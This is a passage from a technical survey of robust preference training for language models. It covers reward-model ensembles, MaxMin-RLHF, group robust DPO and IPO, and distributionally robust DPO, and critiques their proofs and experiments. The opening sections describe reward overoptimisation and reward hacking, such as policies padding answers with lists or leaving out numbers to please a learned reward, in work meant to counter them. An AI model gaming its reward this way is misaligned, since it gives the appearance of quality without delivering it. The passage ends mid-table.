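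An ensemble needs differences of this kind. On a summarisation task with best-of-$n$ sampling, an automatic judge preferred the chosen summary to the starting model's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. Using the minimum was slightly better for small reward models on summarisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse overall than the other ways of combining scores.

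Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that an ensemble can't correct because its members share them. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, but when it was factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids getting them wrong. These tests averaged the ensemble's scores, but taking the minimum can't help much when every scorer makes the same mistake. In the example above, a padded answer C with scores of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.5 would beat A under either rule.

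They suggest that the scorers make the same mistakes because the policy moves far from the training data. Ensembles tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from any data their members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so that their agreement looks like confidence.

Taking the minimum also requires the scorers to share a zero point, which comparisons alone don't provide. Suppose we subtract 5 from both of scorer 3's scores in the table. Its preferences stay the same, but its scores become $-4.1$ for A and $-2.0$ for B. These are now the lowest scores for both answers, so taking the minimum favors B, which only scorer 3, the faulty one, prefers. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

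Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have since looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with several output layers, and reports results as good as a full ensemble's with less time and memory. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites other work in which ensembles of small add-on modules resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers did. Given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared pretraining, the members of each of these ensembles probably share many errors too.

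### Scorers are not groups of people

Taking the minimum over scorers guards against estimation error but does not by itself protect any group of people. Coste and colleagues trained all five members of each ensemble on the same comparisons and varied only the random seeds, so no member represented a particular group. They also flipped some labels to imitate human disagreement, but this method treats disagreement as random error around a single right answer.

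Suppose 70% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer 1 to answer 2 nine times out of ten, and the other 30% have the opposite preference. In the pooled data, answer 1 wins 66% of the comparisons. With enough data, every scorer will give answer 1 a reward about 0.66 higher than answer 2, and so will their minimum. More data brings the scorers' rewards closer together, but they still favor the majority's preference. With less data, using the minimum could hurt the smaller group if the answers that group prefers are rare in the training set and the scorers' rewards for them differ.

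The formula can protect people if each scorer is trained on a different group's comparisons, which is the idea behind max-min alignment. Taking the minimum separately for each answer, as Coste and colleagues do, would favour answers that no group dislikes much. Max-min alignment instead averages each group's reward over all prompts and takes the lowest average, so a group can do badly on some prompts if it does well enough on others.

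## Max-min alignment, 2024

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing ordinary RLHF with max-min alignment, which uses a separate reward model for each group of people. The paper presents an algorithm, experiments with simulated raters, and a theorem about what goes wrong with a single reward.

### How one reward model averages people

Suppose a share $\eta(u)$ of the comparisons comes from group $u$, and a member of that group prefers the first of two answers with probability $p_u$. In the pooled data, the first answer wins with probability

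$$p = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u.$$

A reward model trained on the pooled data has the lowest loss when it predicts this average. The weights $\eta(u)$ reflect how many comparisons each group supplied, so nobody has to choose them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) remarks that this kind of reward learning can act like a hidden social welfare function.

Averaging probabilities can weaken a strong minority preference even when nobody opposes it. Suppose 20% of raters prefer the shorter answer 95% of the time and the other 80% don't care about length. The shorter answer wins 59% of the pooled comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.36. A reward model trained on the minority alone would give a difference of 2.94, about eight times as much. Averaging the two groups' rewards rather than their probabilities would give 0.59.

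### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s average reward under policy $\pi$, minus the usual KL penalty, and let $\pi_u^*$ be the policy that maximises it. Chakraborty and colleagues define the group's alignment gap as $F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})$, where $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the policy trained on the pooled reward. Their lower bound is

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi\, c}{64\,\beta^2 D^2}\;\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big).$$

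The bound assumes that rewards are linear in some fixed features of the prompt and answer. $D$ is the greatest length of a feature vector, and $\lambda_\psi$, an eigenvalue, is positive only if the features vary in every direction. The proof also assumes unlimited data, a single reward that reproduces the pooled preferences exactly, and a policy that gives every answer a probability of at least $c$. (A mixture of groups that each follow the Bradley–Terry model usually doesn't follow it, so the second of these is a real restriction.)

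The most important quantity is $\epsilon$, which measures how unusual group $u$ is. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their preferences. With more, it measures how much further group $u$ is from some other group than any third group is from that same group. The theorem requires $\epsilon$ to be positive because the pooled reward can suit a group perfectly even when that group disagrees with all the others. For example, if three groups of equal size prefer an answer 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the average is 50%, so the pooled reward matches the middle group exactly on this pair. Rui Yang and Han Zhao found an error in this part of the proof in an earlier version of the paper.

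The published proof still has slips. It drops the normalising terms $\log Z(x)$ when it replaces policies with rewards, and it later uses a bound on a distance where it needs the square of that bound, so $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ should be $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$. The constants also depend on quantities that nobody measures for a real language model. The formula therefore gives little information about the size of the gap.

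The basic conclusion doesn't depend on the formula. With the KL penalty, each group has exactly one best policy. The pooled reward leads to that policy only if the differences in reward between answers to each prompt are the same as under the group's own reward. If the group's preferences differ from the average, the two policies differ and the gap is positive.

### What is impossible

Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result rules out less than its name suggests. They measure the gap from a policy made for one group alone, so if two groups want different things, any single policy, including the max-min policy, leaves at least one of them with a gap. The theorem also does not show that RLHF makes the minority worse off than before training.

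It doesn't even rule out using a single reward. If the policy can be any distribution over answers, the minimum and the maximum can change places, as in the theorem by Thudi and Maddison:

$$\max_\pi \min_{q \in \Delta} \Big[\sum_u q_u\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big] = \min_{q \in \Delta} \max_\pi \Big[\sum_u q_u\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big].$$

The max-min policy is therefore the ordinary RLHF policy for one reward, $\sum_u q_u r_u$, with the worst-case weights. What fails is the particular reward that comes from pooling everyone's comparisons. (For a real network the caveat about convexity applies again.)

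### Clustering the raters

To learn separate rewards, developers need to know who belongs to which group. Often they don't, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from the comparisons with a version of the expectation–maximisation algorithm. It starts with a chosen number of reward models and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices taken together.
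2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from the raters assigned to it.

Small differences in probability compound over a rater's comparisons. If one model gives each of ten choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5, the first makes the full set of choices about 29 times more likely. The method therefore needs several comparisons from each person, labelled by rater. It also needs the number of groups in advance, and it assigns each person to exactly one group.

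### The policy loop

The second algorithm trains the policy. In each round, it computes every group's average reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest average, and makes a PPO update to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. If group A has an average reward of 1.2 and group B has 0.4, the update uses only B's reward model. Once B's average exceeds A's, the updates switch to A.

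Max-min alignment comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which selects the outcome that is best for the worst-off person. As a training method, it is cruder than group DRO because it puts all the weight on one group at a time. Chakraborty and colleagues give no guarantee that the training loop converges.

### Sentiment and brevity

In the first experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews from IMDb to suit two simulated groups. The majority, which made up 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and the minority preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

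This is an easy case, because a short, enthusiastic review satisfies both groups, and each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted. The experiment therefore shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when the majority would lose little by accommodating it, but it does not show how max-min training handles a conflict. It also did not include a policy trained on the plain average of the two separate rewards. Such a policy might have done just as well, in which case the improvement would come from using separate reward models and not from maximizing the minimum.

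### Reward accuracy with unequal groups

The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 played the raters, following one of six instructions. In the first pair of groups, one preferred answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on the two groups in different proportions and tested it on each. The last column, which isn't in the paper, weights the two accuracies by the sizes of the groups:

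| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority accuracy (%) | Minority accuracy (%) | Average over raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 68.5 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 68.9 |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1, the reward model is less accurate than guessing for the minority, but its average accuracy over raters is slightly higher than at 1:1, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the problem. Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority has already occurred at 2:1.

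The two accuracies in the first row add up to 137%, which is odd for groups with opposite tastes. If both groups had judged the same pairs and always disagreed, the sum would be 100%, so they must have agreed on many pairs or judged different ones.

### Win rates on Tulu2-7B

For the max-min runs, the researchers trained on 30 simulated raters from each of two groups. After four rounds of clustering, every rater was in the right group. The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preference. The table gives the win rates in per cent. At a ratio of 10:1, the second group in each pair is the minority.

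| Preference | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy enough for an elementary school student | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Only for a PhD student in the field | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Very informative | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly and funny | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The abstract reports a gain of over 33% for minority groups, which matches the relative difference between 60.0 and 45.1 in the second row. This is the most favourable comparison in the table, and it is not quite fair, because the max-min reward models learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, while the single reward model at 10:1 had very few from the minority. The 1:1 column is the better baseline. Max-min training still scores higher than this baseline in all six rows, but by 0.8 to 8.0 points, with an average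 of less than 3. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from balancing the data, as it did with stratified sampling in the image experiments by Sagawa and colleagues.

The test set had only 50 prompts. With one comparison per prompt, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so even the 8-point difference could be due to chance. The advantage over the 10:1 baseline is more convincing because all three minority groups gain 10 to 15 points.

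In the last two rows, max-min training wins more than half of the comparisons on both standards, even though a policy can't be both friendlier and less friendly than the original model. Either the judge was also rewarding some general improvement in the answers, or these results are mostly noise. The first explanation is plausible because GPT-4 simulated the raters and also served as the judge. Simulated raters who all follow one of two short instructions are also much easier to cluster than people, who may agree with different groups on different questions.

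### Small groups get poor reward models

The drawback of separate reward models is that each learns only from its own group's comparisons. The estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with 1% of the data has an error about ten times as large as it would with the full dataset. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the experiment on film reviews with minorities of different sizes. Max-min training brought the two groups' scores near parity only when the minority share reached about 20%. Chakraborty and colleagues had used exactly 20%.

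In a variant where the minority wanted positive reviews and both groups liked short ones, the minority's average score was 0.59 when its share was 1% and 0.67 when it was 20%. A policy trained on the true rewards reached 0.81. Letting the reward models share features learned from both groups' comparisons raised the minority's score at 1% to 0.69. Sharing features seems sensible when the groups have a lot in common, as these two did by design.

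Separate rewards may still be useful. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that learning a separate reward for each cluster of preferences narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

### A minimum needs a common zero

The policy loop treats a reward of 0.4 for group B as worse than 1.2 for group A. Preference comparisons can't establish this, because they don't fix the zero point of each group's reward. Taking a minimum over groups is a non-linear use of reward, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) warn in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that such uses are sensitive to the choice of zero.

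Here are two groups' average rewards under three policies. The last two columns give the lowest reward after a constant shift in all of group B's rewards, which changes none of B's predicted preferences:

| | Group A | Group B | Lowest | Lowest, B shifted by −3 | Lowest, B shifted by +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Policy 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Policy 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
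| Max-min choice | | | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 1 |

The same comparisons can thus justify the compromise, B's favourite or A's favourite. An average of the two rewards, by contrast, selects policy 2 in every case, because shifting a reward by a constant changes all three totals equally.

If one group's rewards happen to lie far below the others', that group will be the lowest in every round of the loop. Training then optimises for that group alone, which makes "max-min" a misleading name. The clustering step is unaffected because it uses only predicted preferences, so the choice of the worst-off group can be arbitrary even when the clusters are perfect.

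In practice, the zero point depends on things like how the network was initialised and regularised. Large differences in reward level do occur. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) found that a single reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gave much higher average rewards to the helpfulness data. The paper calls this unfair, but the two kinds of data have different prompts, so the comparisons alone can't show whether the difference means anything.

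The same issue undermines a lemma by Mukherjee and colleagues, which identifies the lowest-reward group as the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most widely over answers. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is lowest without changing any group's best policy. The lemma therefore can't hold without a rule that fixes the zero point of each group's rewards.

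### Ways to make rewards comparable

One reply is to measure each group's gain over the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_u] \Big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Any shift in a group's rewards now cancels, including one that varies with the prompt. Suppose the starting model in the example has a reward of 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The smallest gains under the three policies are 0, 1 and −1, so policy 2 is best whatever the shift. This takes little compute because it needs only some sampled answers from the starting model. However, it treats the starting model as fair. If that model already suits A much better than B, equal gains preserve the difference.

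Another possibility is to minimise the largest alignment gap, the quantity in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem. Shifts in the reward cancel there too, because the gap compares two policies under the same reward. Somewhat oddly, they prove a result about this gap but train on the level of the reward. Minimising the largest gap would be a form of minimax regret, and would require the same extra training and have the same awkward cases as before.

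Wang and colleagues centre the reward on a reference answer and then apply a log-sigmoid:

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that a rater prefers the answer over the reference. It was used to combine helpfulness with harmlessness, but it would also work for combining the preferences of different groups of people. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of rewards among 64 answers from the starting model.

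The transformation also gives some protection to whichever group does worse, without taking a minimum. Suppose two groups each prefer answer 1 to the reference 90% of the time, while one group prefers answer 2 only 45% of the time and the other 99%. The raw reward differences add up to 4.39 for both answers, so summing them ranks the answers equally. If the groups judge independently, the chance that both prefer the answer to the reference is 81% for answer 1 and 45% for answer 2. But the result depends on the reference, and if that is a stock refusal, one group may find it acceptable while another finds it annoying.

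A common zero point still leaves the unit of measurement open. In the Bradley–Terry model, a group that picks its favourite 95% of the time gets a reward difference of 2.94, and one that picks it 73% of the time gets about 1. The first group may care more, or its members may simply be more consistent. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, note that economists and moral philosophers have long doubted whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. They rescale each person's rewards so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, which removes both the arbitrary zero and the arbitrary unit. For a language model, however, the best and worst policies are hard to find, and they lie where a reward model is least reliable. The rescaling also gives a group with a trivial preference the same range as one with a great deal at stake. (Alamdari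 and colleagues go on to develop rules based on rankings, one of several alternatives to the minimum.)

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) does not use reward levels in training. For each group, it measures the margin by which the best rival policy would beat the current one in pairwise comparisons, and it tries to keep that margin small for all groups at once. It can do this partly because its policy receives a user's group memberships as input and can vary its answers accordingly. The method does not require choosing a zero point for rewards, but the strength of people's preferences remains hard to recover, because when people choose their favourite almost every time, their comparisons no longer show how much they prefer it.

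## Group robust DPO, 2024

Max-min alignment compares groups by reward, which has no fixed zero point. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing groups by their DPO loss, which depends only on differences in reward. Their method, group robust DPO, trains the language model directly on preference comparisons from known groups and gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses.

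### From the DPO loss to the worst group

The derivation is almost the same as for DPO, except that the prompt now names the group. If $x$ is a question, $x_g$ is the same question joined to a label for group $g$, such as the name of a country. A worst-case reward model would minimise the largest group loss,

$$\max_g \; -\mathbb{E}_{(x_g,y_w,y_l)\sim D_g}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_g,y_w) - r(x_g,y_l)\big)\big],$$

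where $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$. As in DPO, we can write the reward as $\beta\,[\rho(x_g,y) + \log Z(x_g)]$. The normalising term $Z(x_g)$ differs between groups, but both answers in a comparison belong to the same group and the same question, so it still cancels. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D_g}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x_g,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x_g,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

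### Why it matters that the prompt names the group

Suppose group A prefers the first of two answers 95% of the time and group B prefers the second 95% of the time. A model that isn't given the group's name has to predict the same preference for both groups. Its worst-case loss is lowest when it predicts a 50% chance that the first answer is preferred, which gives a loss of 0.693 on each group. A model that is given the group's name can predict 95% for A and 5% for B, which gives a loss of 0.199 on each.

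Unlike in MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups don't have to share an answer, so the worst-case weights serve a different purpose. With unlimited data and capacity, training on the average loss would bring every group to its lowest possible loss, because improving one group's answers needn't worsen another's. Ramesh and colleagues prove a related result about the policy step. The ordinary solution with a KL penalty is already the best one for each group separately, so it also solves the worst-case version. In practice, the groups share one network and a limited number of training steps, and some are harder to learn or have less data. The weights correct for this unequal learning and needn't resolve conflicts between the groups' preferences.

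One drawback is that someone has to tell the model which group a user belongs to, and naming the group may do little without training. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) examined questions on which the most common answers of two groups differ. Models fine-tuned for one group picked that group's answer more often than models fine-tuned for another group did, whereas prompting alone barely separated the groups. With DPO, the difference ranged from 0.289 for Democrats to 0.040 for people with middle incomes, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Training doesn't work equally well for every group, although some of this variation may reflect how distinctive each group's opinions are.

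### The algorithm and the correction for group size

The algorithm is a version of the group DRO loop. Let $n_g$ be the number of comparisons from group $g$ and $n$ the total. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group with probability $n_g/n$, then draw one comparison from it and compute its DPO loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell\, n/n_g)$.
3. Rescale all the weights to sum to one.
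4. Take a gradient step on $\ell$, multiplied by $q_g\, n/n_g$.

The factor $n/n_g$ corrects for larger groups being sampled more often. If group A has 80 comparisons and group B has 20, the factor is 1.25 for A and 5 for B. Over 100 draws, A comes up about 80 times and B about 20. If the loss is 0.6 on every comparison, the exponents for each group add up to $60\eta_q$, so the groups' relative weights stay the same. Without the factor, A's weight would grow simply because A is larger.

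(In places the paper writes the DPO loss without its minus sign. Anyone who copied that version into the weight update would give more weight to the groups with the lowest losses.)

Within a group, DPO already gives larger gradients to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The group weight multiplies these gradients, so the largest updates come from misranked pairs in groups with high loss.

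The correction loosens the convergence bound, because a small group now gets a few large updates instead of many small ones. The bound on the expected gap to the best worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, as in ordinary group DRO, but it also grows with $\sqrt{n/n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Drawing the $m$ groups equally often replaces this factor with $\sqrt{m}$, which is never larger. With two groups of 80 and 20 examples, the bound for equal draws is lower by a factor of about 1.6. Ramesh and colleagues still drew groups by size because they considered it the most numerically stable option.

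Like the earlier bound for group DRO, this one covers only the averaged parameters and needs a convex loss. They prove convexity for log-linear policies, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x_g) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top \phi(x_g,y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta^\top \phi(x_g,y'))},$$

with a fixed feature vector $\phi$ for each prompt and answer. In the difference between two log-probabilities the denominator cancels, which leaves a linear function of $\theta$, and $-\log\sigma$ of a linear function is convex. In the experiment with a real language model, they adjusted all the layers and not just the last, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

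### The version with squared loss

A preference dataset often contains only one judgement on each pair of answers. The winner then appears to win 100% of the time, and the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the reward difference grows, without limit. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method from Azar and colleagues, sets a finite target instead. Its loss on a comparison is

$$\Big(\rho_\theta(x_g,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x_g,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

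With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the difference is 5, and the loss rises again if the difference exceeds 5. Group robust IPO uses this loss in the same min-max problem. For log-linear policies and fixed group weights, the best parameters are the closed-form solution of a weighted linear regression, so the model's update needs no learning rate.

### Synthetic tests against importance sampling

Ramesh and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with two groups, eight possible answers and 300 comparisons, repeated over 20 random seeds. The main baseline was importance sampling, which divides the weight of each comparison by the size of its group so that both groups have equal total weight.

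In the first setting, the groups differed only in size, 20% against 80%. Robust training had a slightly lower worst-group loss than importance sampling, but robust IPO only matched importance sampling when both groups' answers had the same features. This is expected because weighting the groups equally already corrects for a difference in size alone.

In the second setting, the groups were the same size, but one was harder to learn because it compared neighbouring answers, while the other compared answers far apart. Importance sampling has no effect here, but robust training lowered the worst-group loss. The advantage of robust training was clearest in the third setting, where the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

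They also measured reward error, the true reward a group loses when it gets the model's top-ranked answer. Robust DPO did best overall on this measure, but robust IPO sometimes overfitted. In one variant of the third setting, robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO and importance sampling but a higher worst-group reward error, so reducing the worst group's loss doesn't guarantee it better answers.

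### Opinion surveys from five countries

The test on real data used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. For each question, it gives the share of people in a country who chose each option. The five groups were Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The model, Google's Gemma-2B, was prompted for the opinion of people in a named country on a question and answered with a letter.

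Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on each country's most common answers, then compared IPO with robust IPO, the squared-loss version of their method, over five seeds. They tested robust DPO only on the synthetic data.

Robust IPO had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst-served group, where accuracy is the share of pairs that the model ranks in the right order. The paper reports these results only in charts, which show worst-group losses of roughly 1,600 to 2,000 and worst-group accuracies of roughly 70 to 75%. The losses are large because $\beta$ was 0.01, which sets the target difference at 50 and the loss before preference training at 2,500. With either method, the worst-served group's loss was still closer to 2,500 than to zero.

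Groups 2 and 5 had the worst results. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan has the most data of the five. The model already ranked these two groups' preference pairs less accurately before preference training, so the researchers attribute the gap to the base model. Their algorithm raised the weights of groups 2 and 5 and lowered those of the other three.

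The effect on the best-served groups is less clear. The gap in loss between group 1, the best served, and group 5 narrowed, partly because the worst-group loss fell, but group 1 may also have got worse. The paper reports each group's final accuracy for robust IPO but not for ordinary IPO, so readers can't calculate how accuracy changed for groups 1, 3 and 4. The researchers expect min-max methods to reduce accuracy for such groups.

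The comparison also omits importance sampling, the baseline that mattered most in the synthetic tests. Besides using different group weights, robust IPO had twice IPO's learning rate, and its schedule lowered the rate when the worst-group loss stopped improving, while IPO's schedule followed the average loss. Some of the worst group's gain may come from tuning these settings for that group. The test sets were also small, with a tenth of each country's questions, or about 31 for China and 71 for Japan. On 57 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, and repeating the training with new seeds doesn't reduce that error if the questions stay the same.

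The stated aim was to match the distribution of opinion in each country, but the training data didn't contain that distribution. In every pair, the country's most common answer was the winner and a randomly chosen other option was the loser. If 40% of people in a country chose one option, 35% a second and 25% a third, the first was always labelled the winner, just as if everyone had chosen it. The experiment therefore measured how well the model predicts a country's most common answer. Predicting survey results also differs from the usual purpose of preference training, which is to give people answers they like.

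### Limits, and a dial between worst and average

Ramesh and colleagues state that their method offers no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. They also accept that the average may suffer, and they propose a compromise. With fixed group weights $\mu_g$ and a trade-off parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1, the objective becomes

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\theta) + \chi \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

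The weight on group $g$ is then $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi q_g$. With five groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi = 0.5$, every group keeps at least 10% of the weight and none can exceed 60%. At $\chi = 0$ with equal $\mu_g$, the method is importance sampling, and at $\chi = 1$ it optimizes the full worst case. In a synthetic test, raising $\chi$ lowered the worst-group loss and raised the average loss. The paper leaves open how to choose $\chi$, which depends on how much average performance people are willing to give up.

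Two later papers reused the method with less success, though neither is a test on groups of people. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, divided a set of texts into six clusters and trained small models on simulated preferences. Their full method protects against several kinds of shift at once. A version that only reweights the groups, and includes group robust DPO as a special case, had these worst-group accuracies (in per cent):

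| Test data | Qwen 0.5B, DPO | Qwen 0.5B, group weights | Llama 1B, DPO | Llama 1B, group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 77.8 | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| Different mix of groups | 76.2 | 76.8 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Reworded prompts | 77.0 | 78.3 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Changed preferences | 78.2 | 79.2 | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| All three changes | 76.4 | 76.1 | 82.6 | 82.9 |

The average change is about a third of a point. Group weights are meant for cases where the mix of groups changes, but even then they gained only 0.6 points on one model and nothing on the other. Clusters of similar texts may not differ enough in difficulty for the weights to help. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 359 pairs of answers about European financial rules. On a scale from 1 to 5, group robust DPO raised the average score by 0.09 and plain DPO by 0.11. They report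 no worst-group score, so the results are little evidence of whether the method improves the worst group, which is its purpose.

### Groups that disagree among themselves

The loss gets round the arbitrary zero of rewards, but it brings back the raw-loss problem from pretraining. Suppose a share $p$ of a group prefers the first of two answers. As *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) sets out, the expected DPO loss is

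$$-p \log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u),$$

where $u$ is the model's reward difference, and the best value is $u = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The loss that remains at that value is the entropy of the group's choices. Here are two groups, one nearly unanimous and one divided, with a model that predicts both perfectly:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that prefers the first answer | 95% | 60% |
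| Best reward difference | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Lowest possible DPO loss | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Lowest possible squared loss, $\beta = 0.01$ | 475 | 2,400 |

With equal starting weights and $\eta_q = 0.5$, the basic group DRO loop raises group 2's weight above 0.99 after 20 updates, although the model has nothing left to learn about that group. Training then almost ignores group 1, and the objective hardly penalizes worse predictions for it. The model's prediction for group 1 could fall from 95% to about 51% before that group's loss reached 0.67 and counted as the worst. The squared loss has the same problem, because even the best possible model can reduce it for group 2 only from 2,500 to 2,400.

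More data won't remove these floors. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that noise in human preferences is inherent, partly because the same person may judge the same pair differently at different times. A large network can get below the floor on its training data by memorising individual judgements, but that doesn't help on new ones.

Neither experiment by Ramesh and colleagues could have revealed the problem, because the labels within a group never conflicted. In the synthetic data, the preferred answer was always the one with the higher reward, and in the survey data it was always the most common one. Disagreement therefore added nothing to the loss, but it would if the comparisons came from individual people.

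### Correcting for disagreement

The obvious remedy is to subtract each group's floor from its loss before updating the weights, as methods based on excess loss do for text. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* does this for groups of people with different recorded tests, though not for preference data. For preferences, one could estimate the floor by fitting a separate model to each group and measuring its loss on held-out comparisons. Asking several people about the same pair would give a more direct estimate of how much they disagree. Both methods are harder to apply to small groups, which are often the ones worst-case training is supposed to help.

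*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* comes closer in theory. It compares a policy only with the best alternative for each group, so a group whose members disagree can still count as well served. It accounts separately for the welfare that members lose because they can't all have their favourite answer. This loss is small when members largely agree, which makes the group's guarantee stronger.

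Other methods limit the damage without removing its cause. *STaR-DRO* caps the extra weight a hard or noisy group can receive and suggests preference training as an extension, but its experiments are on other tasks. The trade-off parameter $\chi$ also acts as a cap. The full method of Jian and Yang could make the damage worse, because it allows for a certain share of flipped labels in each group. Allowing for 40% in one group and 5% in another produces minimum losses of 0.67 and 0.20, the same gap as in the table.

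Subtracting the floor can also hide disagreement between subgroups. Suppose 61% of group 2 choose the first answer 95% of the time, and the other 39% choose the second answer 95% of the time. Together they split 60 to 40. If the prompt named the subgroup, the lowest possible loss would fall from 0.67 to 0.20, so most of the 0.67 is irreducible only because the groups are too coarse. A developer who treated 0.67 as the floor would conclude that the model served group 2 as well as possible, even though 39% of its members usually prefer the second answer.

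## Preference training against shifted or noisy feedback, 2024 to 2026

Group robust DPO needs a group label on every comparison. Other methods start from a single pool of comparisons without group labels and consider every distribution of feedback close to it, as if an adversary could alter the data by up to a fixed amount. Some researchers want to prepare a model for shifted feedback, where later users want something different, while others are concerned with noisy feedback, where some of the recorded choices are wrong. These aims call for nearly opposite treatment of comparisons with a high loss.

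### Three kinds of ball

Let $z$ be a comparison, $\ell_\theta(z)$ its DPO loss and $P$ the training data. With a KL ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell_\theta(z)].$$

The worst distribution in the ball gives comparison $i$ the weight

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}.$$

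A wider ball means a lower temperature $\tau$ and more extreme weights. In practice, researchers often choose $\tau$ directly and let the radius vary.

A chi-squared ball instead limits the average squared relative change in the weights. If no weight would have to be negative, the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. The weights then increase linearly with the loss, so one extreme comparison has less influence than under exponential weights.

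Here are three comparisons with the weights from each method. The last row is Dr. DPO, a method for noisy labels.

| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
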